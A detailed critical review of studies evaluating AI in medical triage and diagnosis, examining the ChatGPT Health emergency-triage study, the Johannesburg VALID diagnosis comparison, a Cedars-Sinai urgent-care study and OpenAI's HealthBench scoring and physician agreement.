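Ashwin Ramaswamy, a urologist, collected the relevant guidelines for every vignette, 75 citations from 56 professional societies in all. Ramaswamy and two co-authors, also doctors, then each assigned a triage level to each vignette. They gave a single level when the evidence pointed to one, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels when both seemed reasonable. These groups, called clear and edge cases in the study, each happened to contain half of the vignettes. The doctors' agreement was 0.90 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

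Using guidelines as the standard lets readers who disagree with a triage level see where it came from, because the study gives citations and reasoning for each vignette. But guidelines are mostly written for doctors who have examined a patient and suspect a particular disease.

The high kappa shows that the three doctors in the ChatGPT Health study agreed closely on triage levels when they used the same file of evidence. Shared guidelines don't guarantee such agreement, as the audit of urology consultations showed. But one of the three had chosen the evidence in that file. Kappa cannot show whether a different selection of guidelines would have led to different levels, or what a doctor would have advised after reading only the patient's message. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the raters as "three independent physicians". They rated independently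 of each other, but all three were authors of the study.

The confidence interval for kappa, 0.88 to 0.92, also looks too narrow. A rough calculation for three doctors who agree this well on 60 vignettes gives about 0.83 to 0.97. The published interval is close to what 960 separate items would give, so the study may have counted each vignette 16 times.

The line between clear and edge cases matters more than the kappa because it determined which emergencies counted. The doctors accepted either C or D for twelve scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, in someone who takes anti-inflammatory painkillers. Telling those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours therefore counted as correct, and 99.5% of ChatGPT Health's answers to these scenarios fell within the accepted range. The 52% comes entirely from the only two scenarios that required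 D.

### Thirty-three answers out of 64

The two scenarios are an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Each had two versions with 16 variants apiece, giving 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 gave level C and none gave a less urgent level.

A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* asked about the small number of emergencies in the study, in an exchange the journal has published. In reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January and reported the results in the final paper. The table shows how many answers advised less than emergency care.

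| Scenario | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. Pooling all six scenarios gives 33 failures in 192 answers, or 17%.

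Neither 52% nor 17% is a rate for real users, because the researchers chose the scenarios. Including ten asthma attacks like this one would have pushed the figure towards 90%, and including ten strokes would have pushed it towards zero. Estimating a rate for users would require a sample of real conversations, in which each emergency appears as often as people ask about it. Another reviewer pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. If so, the emergencies that do reach ChatGPT Health may be mostly less obvious ones, which would make the two original scenarios more relevant than the four textbook ones, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data to check this.

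The number of answers also makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 64 answers were independent, the 52% failure rate would have a confidence interval of about 40% to 63%. But they concern two scenarios, with failure rates of 88% and 16%, and an interval calculated from two rates that far apart would run from 0% to 100%. Even with all six scenarios, the interval would run from 0% to more than 50%. The five Grey Matters cases had the same problem. The reviewer who had asked about the emergencies wrote that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed.

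The 16 variants can also show whether a detail that should not matter changes the advice. In the edge cases, the answer differed from the one given to the plainest variant 3% of the time when nobody played down the symptoms and 13% when somebody did. Only 21 of the 40 changed answers moved towards less urgent care. Either of two levels was acceptable in the edge cases, and only 3 of the 480 answers fell below the lower one. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing ChatGPT Health as easily persuaded by friends and family.

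Later reports often lost the denominator. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* told British family doctors that ChatGPT had under-triaged more than half of the cases it was given. In fact, 46 of all 960 answers, or about 5%, under-triaged the case. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a later triage test, cites the figure as 51.6% of clear emergency vignettes, of which there were four.

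### The authors' defence

Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that the emergency sample is small, but argue that the failures in it are unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. They quote the explanations given with the wrong triage letters. In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the asthma case, it noted a warning sign in the blood test but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problem was with cases that had an "element of time", where a patient who is stable now may not be in a few hours.

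The stated confidence was not a useful sign of error. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also used four levels of urgency, chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

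The defence is convincing for ketoacidosis. The blood results met the diagnostic criteria, ChatGPT Health identified the disease, and even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment. But ChatGPT Health made that mistake in only 5 of 32 answers.

The asthma label is much less certain. The patient is 36, has wheezed for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. The study's justification for D is the patient's low blood oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and reduced peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out), which suggest that the lungs are starting to fail. Those measurements appear in only one version of the vignette. The other version had the same label without them, and it accounted for 15 of the 28 asthma failures. A clinician who later audited the scoring for another research group did not think the case required D. If the three doctors had accepted C or D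 for asthma, as they did for appendicitis, the headline figure would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

The study kept the same triage label when it removed evidence, which also affects its other main finding, that ChatGPT Health told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. It gave this advice in 34% of answers when the message included reassuring measurements and in 95% when it did not. One of these patients was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, whom the doctors assigned to level A. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 answers, and that advice is hard to fault because the message does not rule out causes more serious than haemorrhoids.

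Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that real users would probably get worse advice because the study's vignettes are tidy and complete. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, sees the result as a clear risk to patients and compares it with a British trial in which accuracy fell sharply when members of the public wrote the messages. The argument that less complete messages lead to worse advice is plausible, but the study's own emergency cases don't support it. The tool failed in 18 of 32 answers to messages with measurements and in 15 answers to the sparser messages. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that emergency referral is within the tool's scope, since OpenAI's own benchmark, HealthBench, tests for it.

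These objections apply less to the finding about suicide, because part of it needs no reference standard. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. Normal blood tests do not make someone less suicidal, so one of those two behaviours must be wrong, whichever level of urgency is correct. The researchers then tested seven such scenarios, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

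Nadkarni's further claim that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk" is weaker. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners came from one of the three scenarios.

### A letter or an answer in words

In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera published a partial replication arguing that much of the triage failure came from the exam format, which required the chatbot to reply with a letter, something ordinary users don't ask for. The revised version from October, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), keeps the original experiment and adds a larger one that partly contradicts it.

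The original experiment tested five models on 17 scenarios. On average, the models chose the right level 6.4 percentage points more often when they answered an ordinary message in their own words than under exam conditions. The most striking result came from one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced to choose a letter | Free text |
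|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The researchers also added the exam instructions one at a time on two emergency cases. For GPT-5.2, the ban on clarifying questions and the 150-word limit made no difference, but letting the model answer in words raised its score from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

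This experiment had its own problems with cases and standards. Language models wrote the scenarios under a doctor's direction, and automated judges converted the free-text answers into triage levels. The researchers tested the models directly rather than ChatGPT Health, which may have its own instructions and settings. Each model's 25 answers all concern a single patient, the same weakness as in Mount Sinai's 64. Removing the exam format did not always improve results. The Claude models had no room to improve on the asthma case, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse over the 17 scenarios when it received realistic messages and could answer freely.

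For the October version, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes in four formats: the original prompt, the same text without the exam instructions, a message rewritten in a patient's words, and that message with a request for a single letter. Overall accuracy now fell slightly with free text, from 81.8% for the original prompt to 78.7% for the patient's words, but rose to 84.4% when the models had to answer the patient's words with a letter.

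The differences were much larger on the four vignettes used to calculate the 52% figure. The table shows how often models recommended emergency care. Two automated judges scored the free-text answers, and the second judge's count is in brackets where it differs from the first's.

| Vignette | Original prompt | Exam instructions removed | Patient's words, free text | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
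| Ketoacidosis with blood results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 of 6 (5 of 6) | 3 of 12 (6 of 12) | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 of 6 (6 of 6) | 7 of 12 (8 of 12) | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

(The 17% for the original prompt matches the pooled figure for ChatGPT Health only by coincidence.)

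Free text had improved three models' results in March, but in October the failure rate with free text was 50%, and every failure was a C. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically recognised the disease and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they rated this advice C.

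The four-letter scale makes this worse because it has no level for same-day care. C allows up to two days and D means now, so a judge has to round same-day advice down to C or up to D. When the two judges read the same six answers to one ketoacidosis message, one counted a single emergency referral and the other counted five.

The clinician who audited a sample of answers agreed that the two from these vignettes amounted to a C and rated both as appropriate and safe, but this is only one clinician's view of two answers. A patient who badly wants to stay at home might also stop reading before the part about the emergency department, and neither the letter assigned to an answer nor a judge's rating can measure that.

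Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation fixes triage, and softened the title, which had blamed the format rather than the models. They also acknowledge that the model generates a new answer for each format. Having to choose a letter may make a model more cautious, so the experiment cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Their comparison with ChatGPT Health is also limited because they used only the plainest variant of each vignette. On those four messages, ChatGPT Health advised less than emergency care once.

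The choice of variant can strongly affect some models' recommendations. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis message that left out blood results. It recommended emergency care in all eight where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight where somebody did. A test using only the plainest variants would miss this failure.

In a companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined where the answer format takes effect in three smaller open models. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity while it read the vignettes. The classifiers could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whether the prompt asked for a letter or for free text. The signal was weaker when the model chose its letter, which suggests that the format mostly affects the choice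 of answer, not the reading of the case. Free text raised accuracy by 17 points for the smallest model and lowered it by 10 and 7 points for the other two, although the 7-point drop was not statistically significant.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI welcomed the research but rejected the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to DHInsights, the company argues that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations with follow-up questions, while the study allowed one message and one reply. Nadkarni answered, also in Healthcare Brew, that people will use the tool for emergencies whatever OpenAI intends, so researchers need to find out where it fails.

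OpenAI is right that the test banned a normal part of triage, asking the patient questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make the same criticism of their own experiment. Among 720 free-text answers, 60% made the advice depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question that nobody answered. The researchers propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it advises and everyone tested faces the same patient.

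But the objection only helps OpenAI if the models ask for more information when they should. Hua and colleagues tested this on 11 models with cases that release the patient's information in up to three steps. At each step, the correct response is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. When the correct response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next. The benchmark has its own weaknesses. GPT-5.5 both helped to construct the cases and classified the models' answers. The benchmark's urgent level also combines same-day and emergency care, so it would count as correct most of the free-text answers that scored as failures on the Mount Sinai vignettes, but it would also accept telling someone with a stroke to see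 a family doctor that afternoon.

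## Specialist panels and ward diagnoses: hospital records in Johannesburg

Unlike the ChatGPT Health study, VALID (Validation of LLMs versus Doctors in Diagnosis) had a human comparator. Bassett and colleagues compared the diagnoses that ward doctors had already recorded with those of ten AI models, all since superseded, so they did not need to recruit doctors for the comparison. The records came from 539 adults and children discharged between March and October 2025 from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg.

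Panels of two senior specialists set the reference standard for 300 of the patients. The researchers picked 139 of these, the Balanced subset, more or less at random, with some balancing across types of disease. They picked the other 161, the Discordant subset, because the models' diagnoses for them differed most from the ward's.

Every patient had laboratory results and at least one other investigation, such as a scan or an ECG. The researchers left out simple cases and cases missing an essential test, such as suspected pneumonia without a chest X-ray. The results therefore apply to patients who had been investigated fairly thoroughly.

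### One patient, step by step

One patient in the study collapsed, became weak on the right side and had trouble speaking. Two specialists separately read the patient's record, which contained the doctors' notes, vital signs, laboratory results, radiology reports and scans. They then met and agreed that the patient had had an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, in the left side of the brain. They wrote down their reasoning, including that a CT scan showed no bleeding.

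They looked at the ward's diagnosis only after this, and recorded whether they agreed with it. Last, they scored one answer from a randomly chosen model, on a scale of 1 to 5, for its diagnosis, differential diagnosis, reasoning, and patient safety. Patient safety meant how little harm would follow from treating the patient on the model's diagnosis if the panel's was right.

The model had also diagnosed an ischaemic stroke, and the panel gave the model's reasoning a generous 5 out of 5. The model wrote that CT images, "particularly with contrast", would help to rule out a bleed, although the scan had already been done. Doctors normally look for a bleed on a scan without contrast, because contrast and fresh blood both show up white.

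The panels had the same admission record as the models and nothing later, whereas the doctors who set the standard for the Boston emergency patients could read records of later visits. In Johannesburg, the AI may therefore share errors with the panel that the treating doctor does not make. A ward doctor who diagnosed correctly after noticing a symptom at the bedside that the notes left out would lose marks.

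### The ward's diagnosis as comparator

The panels agreed with the ward's diagnosis in 163 of the 300 cases and disagreed in 137. These figures do not estimate the ward's error rate, since more than half of the cases were selected because the models had disagreed with the ward's diagnosis.

The table shows average scores from 1 to 5, which combine the diagnosis (40%), patient safety (40%) and the differential diagnosis (20%). The last column covers 20 cases that more senior panels judged again.

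| | Balanced (139 cases) | Discordant (161 cases) | Tie-breaker (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against | Specialist panel | Specialist panel | Senior panel |
| GPT-5.1, the top model | 3.43 | 3.28 | 3.29 |
| Average of the ten models | 3.20 | 3.01 | 2.93 |
| Ward doctors | 2.63 | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| Specialist panel | – | – | 2.57 |

Choosing cases by disagreement did little to distort the comparison with the ward. The models' average lead was 0.57 points on the Balanced cases and 0.62 on the Discordant ones. The models and the ward both scored lower on the Discordant cases, which were probably harder.

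The ward doctors were also at a disadvantage because they wrote their notes to look after patients, and often didn't list alternative diagnoses. They averaged 1.99 for the differential diagnosis, against 2.73 for the models on the Balanced cases. That difference accounts for about a quarter of the models' lead. On the diagnosis alone, the models led by 0.37 points. The models also depended on ward staff, who had taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the tests. Bassett and colleagues write that the comparison does not imply that the clinicians underperformed, and describe it as a baseline from busy wards with incomplete information.

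The scoring was also lenient toward some models. Anthropic's two models accepted at most 100 images, so they answered only about 65% of cases, and the researchers left the unanswered cases out of their averages. The ranking of the leading models hardly changed on the 195 cases that every model answered, but the unanswered cases would matter to a hospital.

### A jury of three models

Scoring every answer on four qualities took more than 10,000 judgements, too many for the specialists. Bassett and colleagues gave most of the scoring to three automated judges (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1) and averaged their scores. The judges received the panel's diagnosis and the answer to be marked, but not the patient's record or the identity of whoever had written the answer.

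Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning as well as Expert*, the companion paper on the jury, that the jury marked about one point lower than the panels. To correct for this, they fitted a curve to the 330 answers that both had scored, 300 from models and 30 from the ward. The curve converts each jury score into the panel score that typically went with it. They used isotonic regression, which requires only that a higher jury score never converts to a lower panel score.

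The correction roughly halves the headline result, GPT-5.1's lead over the ward across all 300 cases, from 0.85 points to 0.44, because the panels had given fairly high marks to many answers that the jury marked low. The safety result changes even more. On the jury's own scores, 22% of ward diagnoses and 10% of GPT-5.1's fell below 2, the threshold for a severe risk to the patient. On corrected scores, with the threshold moved to 2.5, only 5 of 300 ward diagnoses and 1 of 288 from GPT-5.1 fell below it. The researchers point out that the 2.5 threshold is much stricter, but the comparison shows that the apparent danger depends heavily on the grader.

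The corrected scores should be closer to what the specialists would have given. But with only 30 ward diagnoses in the training set, the curve mostly reflects how the jury treats answers from models.

There is also a conflict of interest, because all three judges were among the ten models tested, and their makers had built every model except xAI's Grok. Rouillard and colleagues checked whether judges gave higher marks to models from their own company, after adjusting for case difficulty and each judge's strictness. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.04 points, far too small to explain a half-point lead over the ward.

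The check would miss a preference that all three judges share. A model's answer is usually fluent and complete, while a ward diagnosis may be a few words in a busy doctor's notes. If every judge gives fuller answers higher marks, ward diagnoses will score lower even though no judge favours its own company's model. Comparing the panels' scores with the jury's on ward diagnoses alone would test this directly, but 30 is a small sample for that.

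The evidence that the jury can stand in for doctors is mixed. A second human panel rescored 30 of the model answers, using the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning but not the patient's record. Its diagnosis scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the first panel's, against 0.68 for the jury. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order.) Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with the panels better than other doctors do. But the human figure rests on 30 answers and could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67, and averaging three judges removes some of the noise in a single panel's score. The second panel was also closer than the jury to the first panel in how strictly it marked.

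### Twenty cases for the senior panels

The researchers next tested their own reference standard. They chose the 20 cases, ten adults and ten children, where the models' diagnoses differed most from the panel's. The two most senior panels, which could see both sets of diagnoses, judged these cases again. The jury then scored everyone against the senior panels' diagnoses.

Bassett and colleagues conclude that the models did better than the expert panels. They report that nine of the ten models were ahead in the text, but seven in a table caption. The scores in the table support nine, though one of those leads is only 0.03 points. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 20 cases, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were ahead with a probability above 95%. The paper gives only average scores, not the number of cases in which the seniors sided with the models, sided with the first panel or rejected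 both.

Selecting cases by disagreement can be a valid way to compare two diagnosticians. When they agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the cases where they differ show which is more accurate. If the seniors had judged all of those cases, or a random sample of them, the side that was right more often would be the more accurate one over all 300.

The seniors judged only the 20 most extreme cases, where nearly all the models had opposed the panel. A panel is more likely to have made a mistake when ten models contradict it than when one does. Suppose that GPT-5.1 differs from the panel on 100 patients, and that one of the two is always right. The seniors back GPT-5.1 in 14 of the 20 extreme cases, but would have backed it in only 24 of the other 80. The panel would then be right in only 6 of the 20 cases judged, but in 62 of all 100 disputes. These numbers are invented, but the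 study doesn't rule out a similar pattern.

Bassett and colleagues do not report hiding from the seniors which diagnosis came from the models. They describe the seniors' role as breaking "the deadlock between humans and AI", so the seniors presumably knew. That could have biased them either way, since a senior doctor might trust a colleague over a machine or find it hard to overrule several models that agree. Ismail Kalla, one of the panel doctors, is also a joint senior author of the study. A safer design would have had the seniors diagnose each patient from the record alone, then compare the two diagnoses without labels.

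The review also found that the models had mistakenly received the radiology reports as images of 128 by 128 pixels, too small to read. The researchers reran every case with legible reports and published the new scores. The seniors therefore probably saw answers from the first run, while the jury scored answers from the second. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro became available only at the end of the study, so the seniors may never have seen an answer from either. If so, the two best results cannot be due to seniors copying those models' answers, though older models that gave similar answers could still have influenced them.

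The evidence supports a narrower conclusion that some of the models' apparent failures were the panels' mistakes. The first panels averaged only 2.57 against the seniors, who worked from the same records, so specialists often differed on these patients. The models averaged 2.93, which was not close to the seniors either. Bassett and colleagues say the tie-breaker results are only indicative because they did not choose the cases at random.

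In August 2026 the team submitted a new manuscript, *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract replaces the ten separate comparisons with one, in which a "predefined" ensemble of three models beat the panels with 97% probability. This would prevent the researchers from picking the winning models afterwards only if they fixed the ensemble before seeing the tie-breaker scores, and it would not make the 20 cases any more typical.

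### Urgent care in Los Angeles

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) dealt with the selection problem in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* by reviewing both disagreements and agreements between the AI and the doctors. They studied a virtual urgent care clinic that the Cedars-Sinai hospital group runs with the technology company K Health. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat, the AI suggests a diagnosis and treatment, and a doctor then sees the patient by video. The AI combines conventional prediction models with rules from medical guidelines and is not a generative model, but the same questions of measurement apply.

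The sample was 461 visits from June and July 2024. The AI and the doctor agreed on everything in 262 of them, including the type of diagnosis, drugs and doses, laboratory tests and referrals. Experienced physicians reviewed a random 85 of these and all 199 visits with any disagreement. The researchers then counted each of the 85 agreements about three times so that the results represent all 461 visits. The senior panels in Johannesburg had no such sample of ordinary cases.

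Two reviewers separately graded the AI's and the doctor's recommendations for each visit as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. A third reviewer joined them if their grades were more than one step apart. The AI's recommendations were graded optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' in 67.1%. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) reported that the AI's recommendations "were graded higher than physician decisions", though the two got the same grade in two-thirds of visits.

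| Symptoms | AI graded better | Doctor graded better |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Urinary | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Respiratory | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Vaginal | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Urinary complaints made up a fifth of the visits but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's net advantage. The grading rules help explain this. A doctor who treated a recurrent urinary infection without ordering a urine test and culture was graded "inadequate", because guidelines call for both. Some of the AI's rules also came from guidelines, so the AI and the reference standard shared a source. Following guidelines is usually good practice, but a doctor with a sensible reason to depart from them could be marked down if the reviewers didn't recognise it.

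Unlike the Johannesburg panels, the reviewers did not write down their own diagnosis before reading the two they were grading. They also knew which was the AI's because the formats were so different. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading. Zeltzer and colleagues calculated the reported kappa of 0.756 from the final grades, after some reviewers had discussed their differences. A third reviewer had to join for 114 of the 199 disagreements, so the reviewers must have agreed much less well on first reading.

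The selection of visits also favoured the AI. The researchers included only five groups of symptoms for which earlier work had found it accurate. They excluded another 133 visits because the AI gave no recommendations, as happens when its confidence is low about whether the patient needs an emergency department. If those visits counted against the AI, its share of optimal recommendations would fall from 77% to about 60%. The doctors' 67% would probably fall too, since these patients may have been harder to assess, but the doctors had to treat them anyway.

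Other features of the study favoured the doctors. They made their decisions after talking to the patient, while the AI had only the chat and the medical record. Some patients changed their story between the two, and the reviewers, who read the transcript of the video visit, could mark the AI down for missing information it had never received. The doctors may also have read the AI's suggestions before deciding, though they had to scroll down the screen to see them. In ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*, Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author, says the main uncertainty is whether they did. If many did, the study compared the AI with doctors who already had its help, and its lead over unaided doctors could be larger.

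Zeltzer and colleagues had no follow-up data, so they could not check whether patients who got the recommended tests recovered sooner than those who did not.

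## Scoring against doctors who disagree: HealthBench and script concordance tests

Researchers in Johannesburg and Los Angeles settled disagreements between doctors by having them confer or by bringing in another doctor. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, instead gives full weight to what a doctor wrote in the rubric, even if other doctors would have left it out. Script concordance tests, which medical educators have used for decades, put each question to a panel of experts and give partial credit for the panel's less popular answers. Models have outscored doctors on HealthBench, but experienced doctors have outscored models on script concordance tests. One of the models they outscored was o1-preview, which had scored a median of 89% on the Grey Matters cases, against 34% for doctors without AI.

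### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model being tested must answer. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built the test with 262 doctors practising in 60 countries, and every conversation has its own rubric. TechRound reports 48,562 rubric items in total.

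Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the reply and decides which items it meets. The score is then

(points for all the items met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points)

Suppose someone writes that a neighbour won't wake up. The rubric gives 10 points for advice to call an ambulance immediately, 6 for checking whether the neighbour is breathing, 4 for explaining what to tell the operator, and −8 for suggesting a drink of water. A reply that covers the ambulance and the operator but also suggests water scores 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Without the water it would score 70%. Digital Health Insights reports that one reply to a real HealthBench question about an unresponsive neighbour scored 77% because it began with calling emergency services and explained how to describe the situation to them.

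The penalties fix part of the problem with the Grey Matters rubrics, which never deducted points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It used 41,180 items from 3,474 conversations, and 30% of the items described content to avoid. But a penalty only works if the doctor who wrote the rubric foresaw the mistake, and a reply that includes more content can still earn more points.

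About 85% of those items each applied to only one conversation. The rest came from 34 "consensus" items, each endorsed by at least two doctors, that HealthBench reuses across conversations. OpenAI has published scores for its own models on the whole test and on the consensus items alone.

| Model | Whole test | Consensus items only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 91.5% |
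| o3 | 59.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 67.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 35 points on the whole test and by 7 on the consensus items. Even the oldest of these models usually met the consensus items, which describe what doctors agreed a reply should do. Most of the difference between models therefore comes from items that did not need a second doctor's endorsement. This does not show that those items are arbitrary, because the consensus items may be easier.

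### Doctors' replies as the baseline

OpenAI also asked doctors to write replies, either on their own or by improving replies that models had written. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve on replies from September 2024 models, while doctors working alone had the lowest scores. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors unaided. Digital Health Insights adds that the human replies were by then no longer significantly better than the AI's. Only doctors who started from a model's draft beat the 2024 models, although Digital Health Insights reports that result for physician-written responses in general.

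OpenAI concluded that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark". That is accurate, but doctors don't usually write long replies in a chat window. Doctors also wrote the rubrics, yet doctors got the lowest scores on them. This is probably because a doctor writing a rubric tries to list everything a good reply could include, while a doctor answering a patient picks a few important points.

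The editing results support this explanation. Doctors could improve the 2024 models' replies, so they knew things that the models had left out. Yet they scored lower than the same models when they wrote without a draft, so their unaided scores must have understated what they knew. Editing stopped helping once the drafts covered nearly everything the doctors would have added.

Developers can also train models on rubrics. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites research that used rubric items as training rewards and substantially improved HealthBench results. The doctors had no comparable practice with the rubrics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains that the company uses HealthBench to track ChatGPT's progress on health questions, so it has a strong incentive to improve on what the rubrics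 reward.

### A stronger baseline in HealthBench Professional

OpenAI gave doctors better conditions in its follow-up test, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). The test uses conversations between doctors and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical work. The doctors had asked for help with patient care, documents and medical research. At least three doctors wrote and revised each rubric. To set the human baseline, a doctor from the relevant specialty answered each of the 525 tasks with unlimited time and web access. The scoring adjusts for the length of answers, because length can influence automated graders.

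The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The doctors tied with one general-purpose model, beat another and came within 5 points of the rest. Only ChatGPT for Clinicians was far ahead, scoring 11 points higher than the model it runs on, more than twice that model's lead over the doctors. The Decoder notes that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that gain comes from the product's clinical features and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. The conversations took place in ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the tasks may suit it.

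However, the choice of tasks probably worked against OpenAI's models. Hicks and colleagues drew the tasks from a pool of 15,079 conversations and oversampled those that recent OpenAI models handled badly by a factor of about 3.5. In about a third of the tasks, doctors were trying to make a model fail. Doctors find different questions hard than models do, so the models' lead would probably have been larger on a random sample of the same pool.

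The original HealthBench has since become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, tested it on eight current models and dropped it because it didn't distinguish between them well enough. *InclusionMed* kept HealthBench Professional and ran 22 models on it. The ten models that ranked highest across the whole collection all did better on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions. A high overall score can therefore come partly from writing well, and doctors who dislike typing lose points for their writing.

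### How often the doctors disagreed

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading by having doctors grade some of the same replies. The 186 doctors judged 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one of the 34 consensus items. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Of the cases, 94% had exactly two graders, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

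The doctors agreed in 77.5% of cases, but they would have agreed in about 65% by chance, because they judged that replies met the item 77% of the time. This gives a kappa of about 0.37. The ten doctors in the German study by Philipp and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.61, but they were judging short factual answers and had the correct answer in front of them.

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to split the variation in the yes/no judgements by source. Differences in strictness between doctors explained 2.4%. The rubric item explained 15.8%, since replies meet some items far more often than others. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

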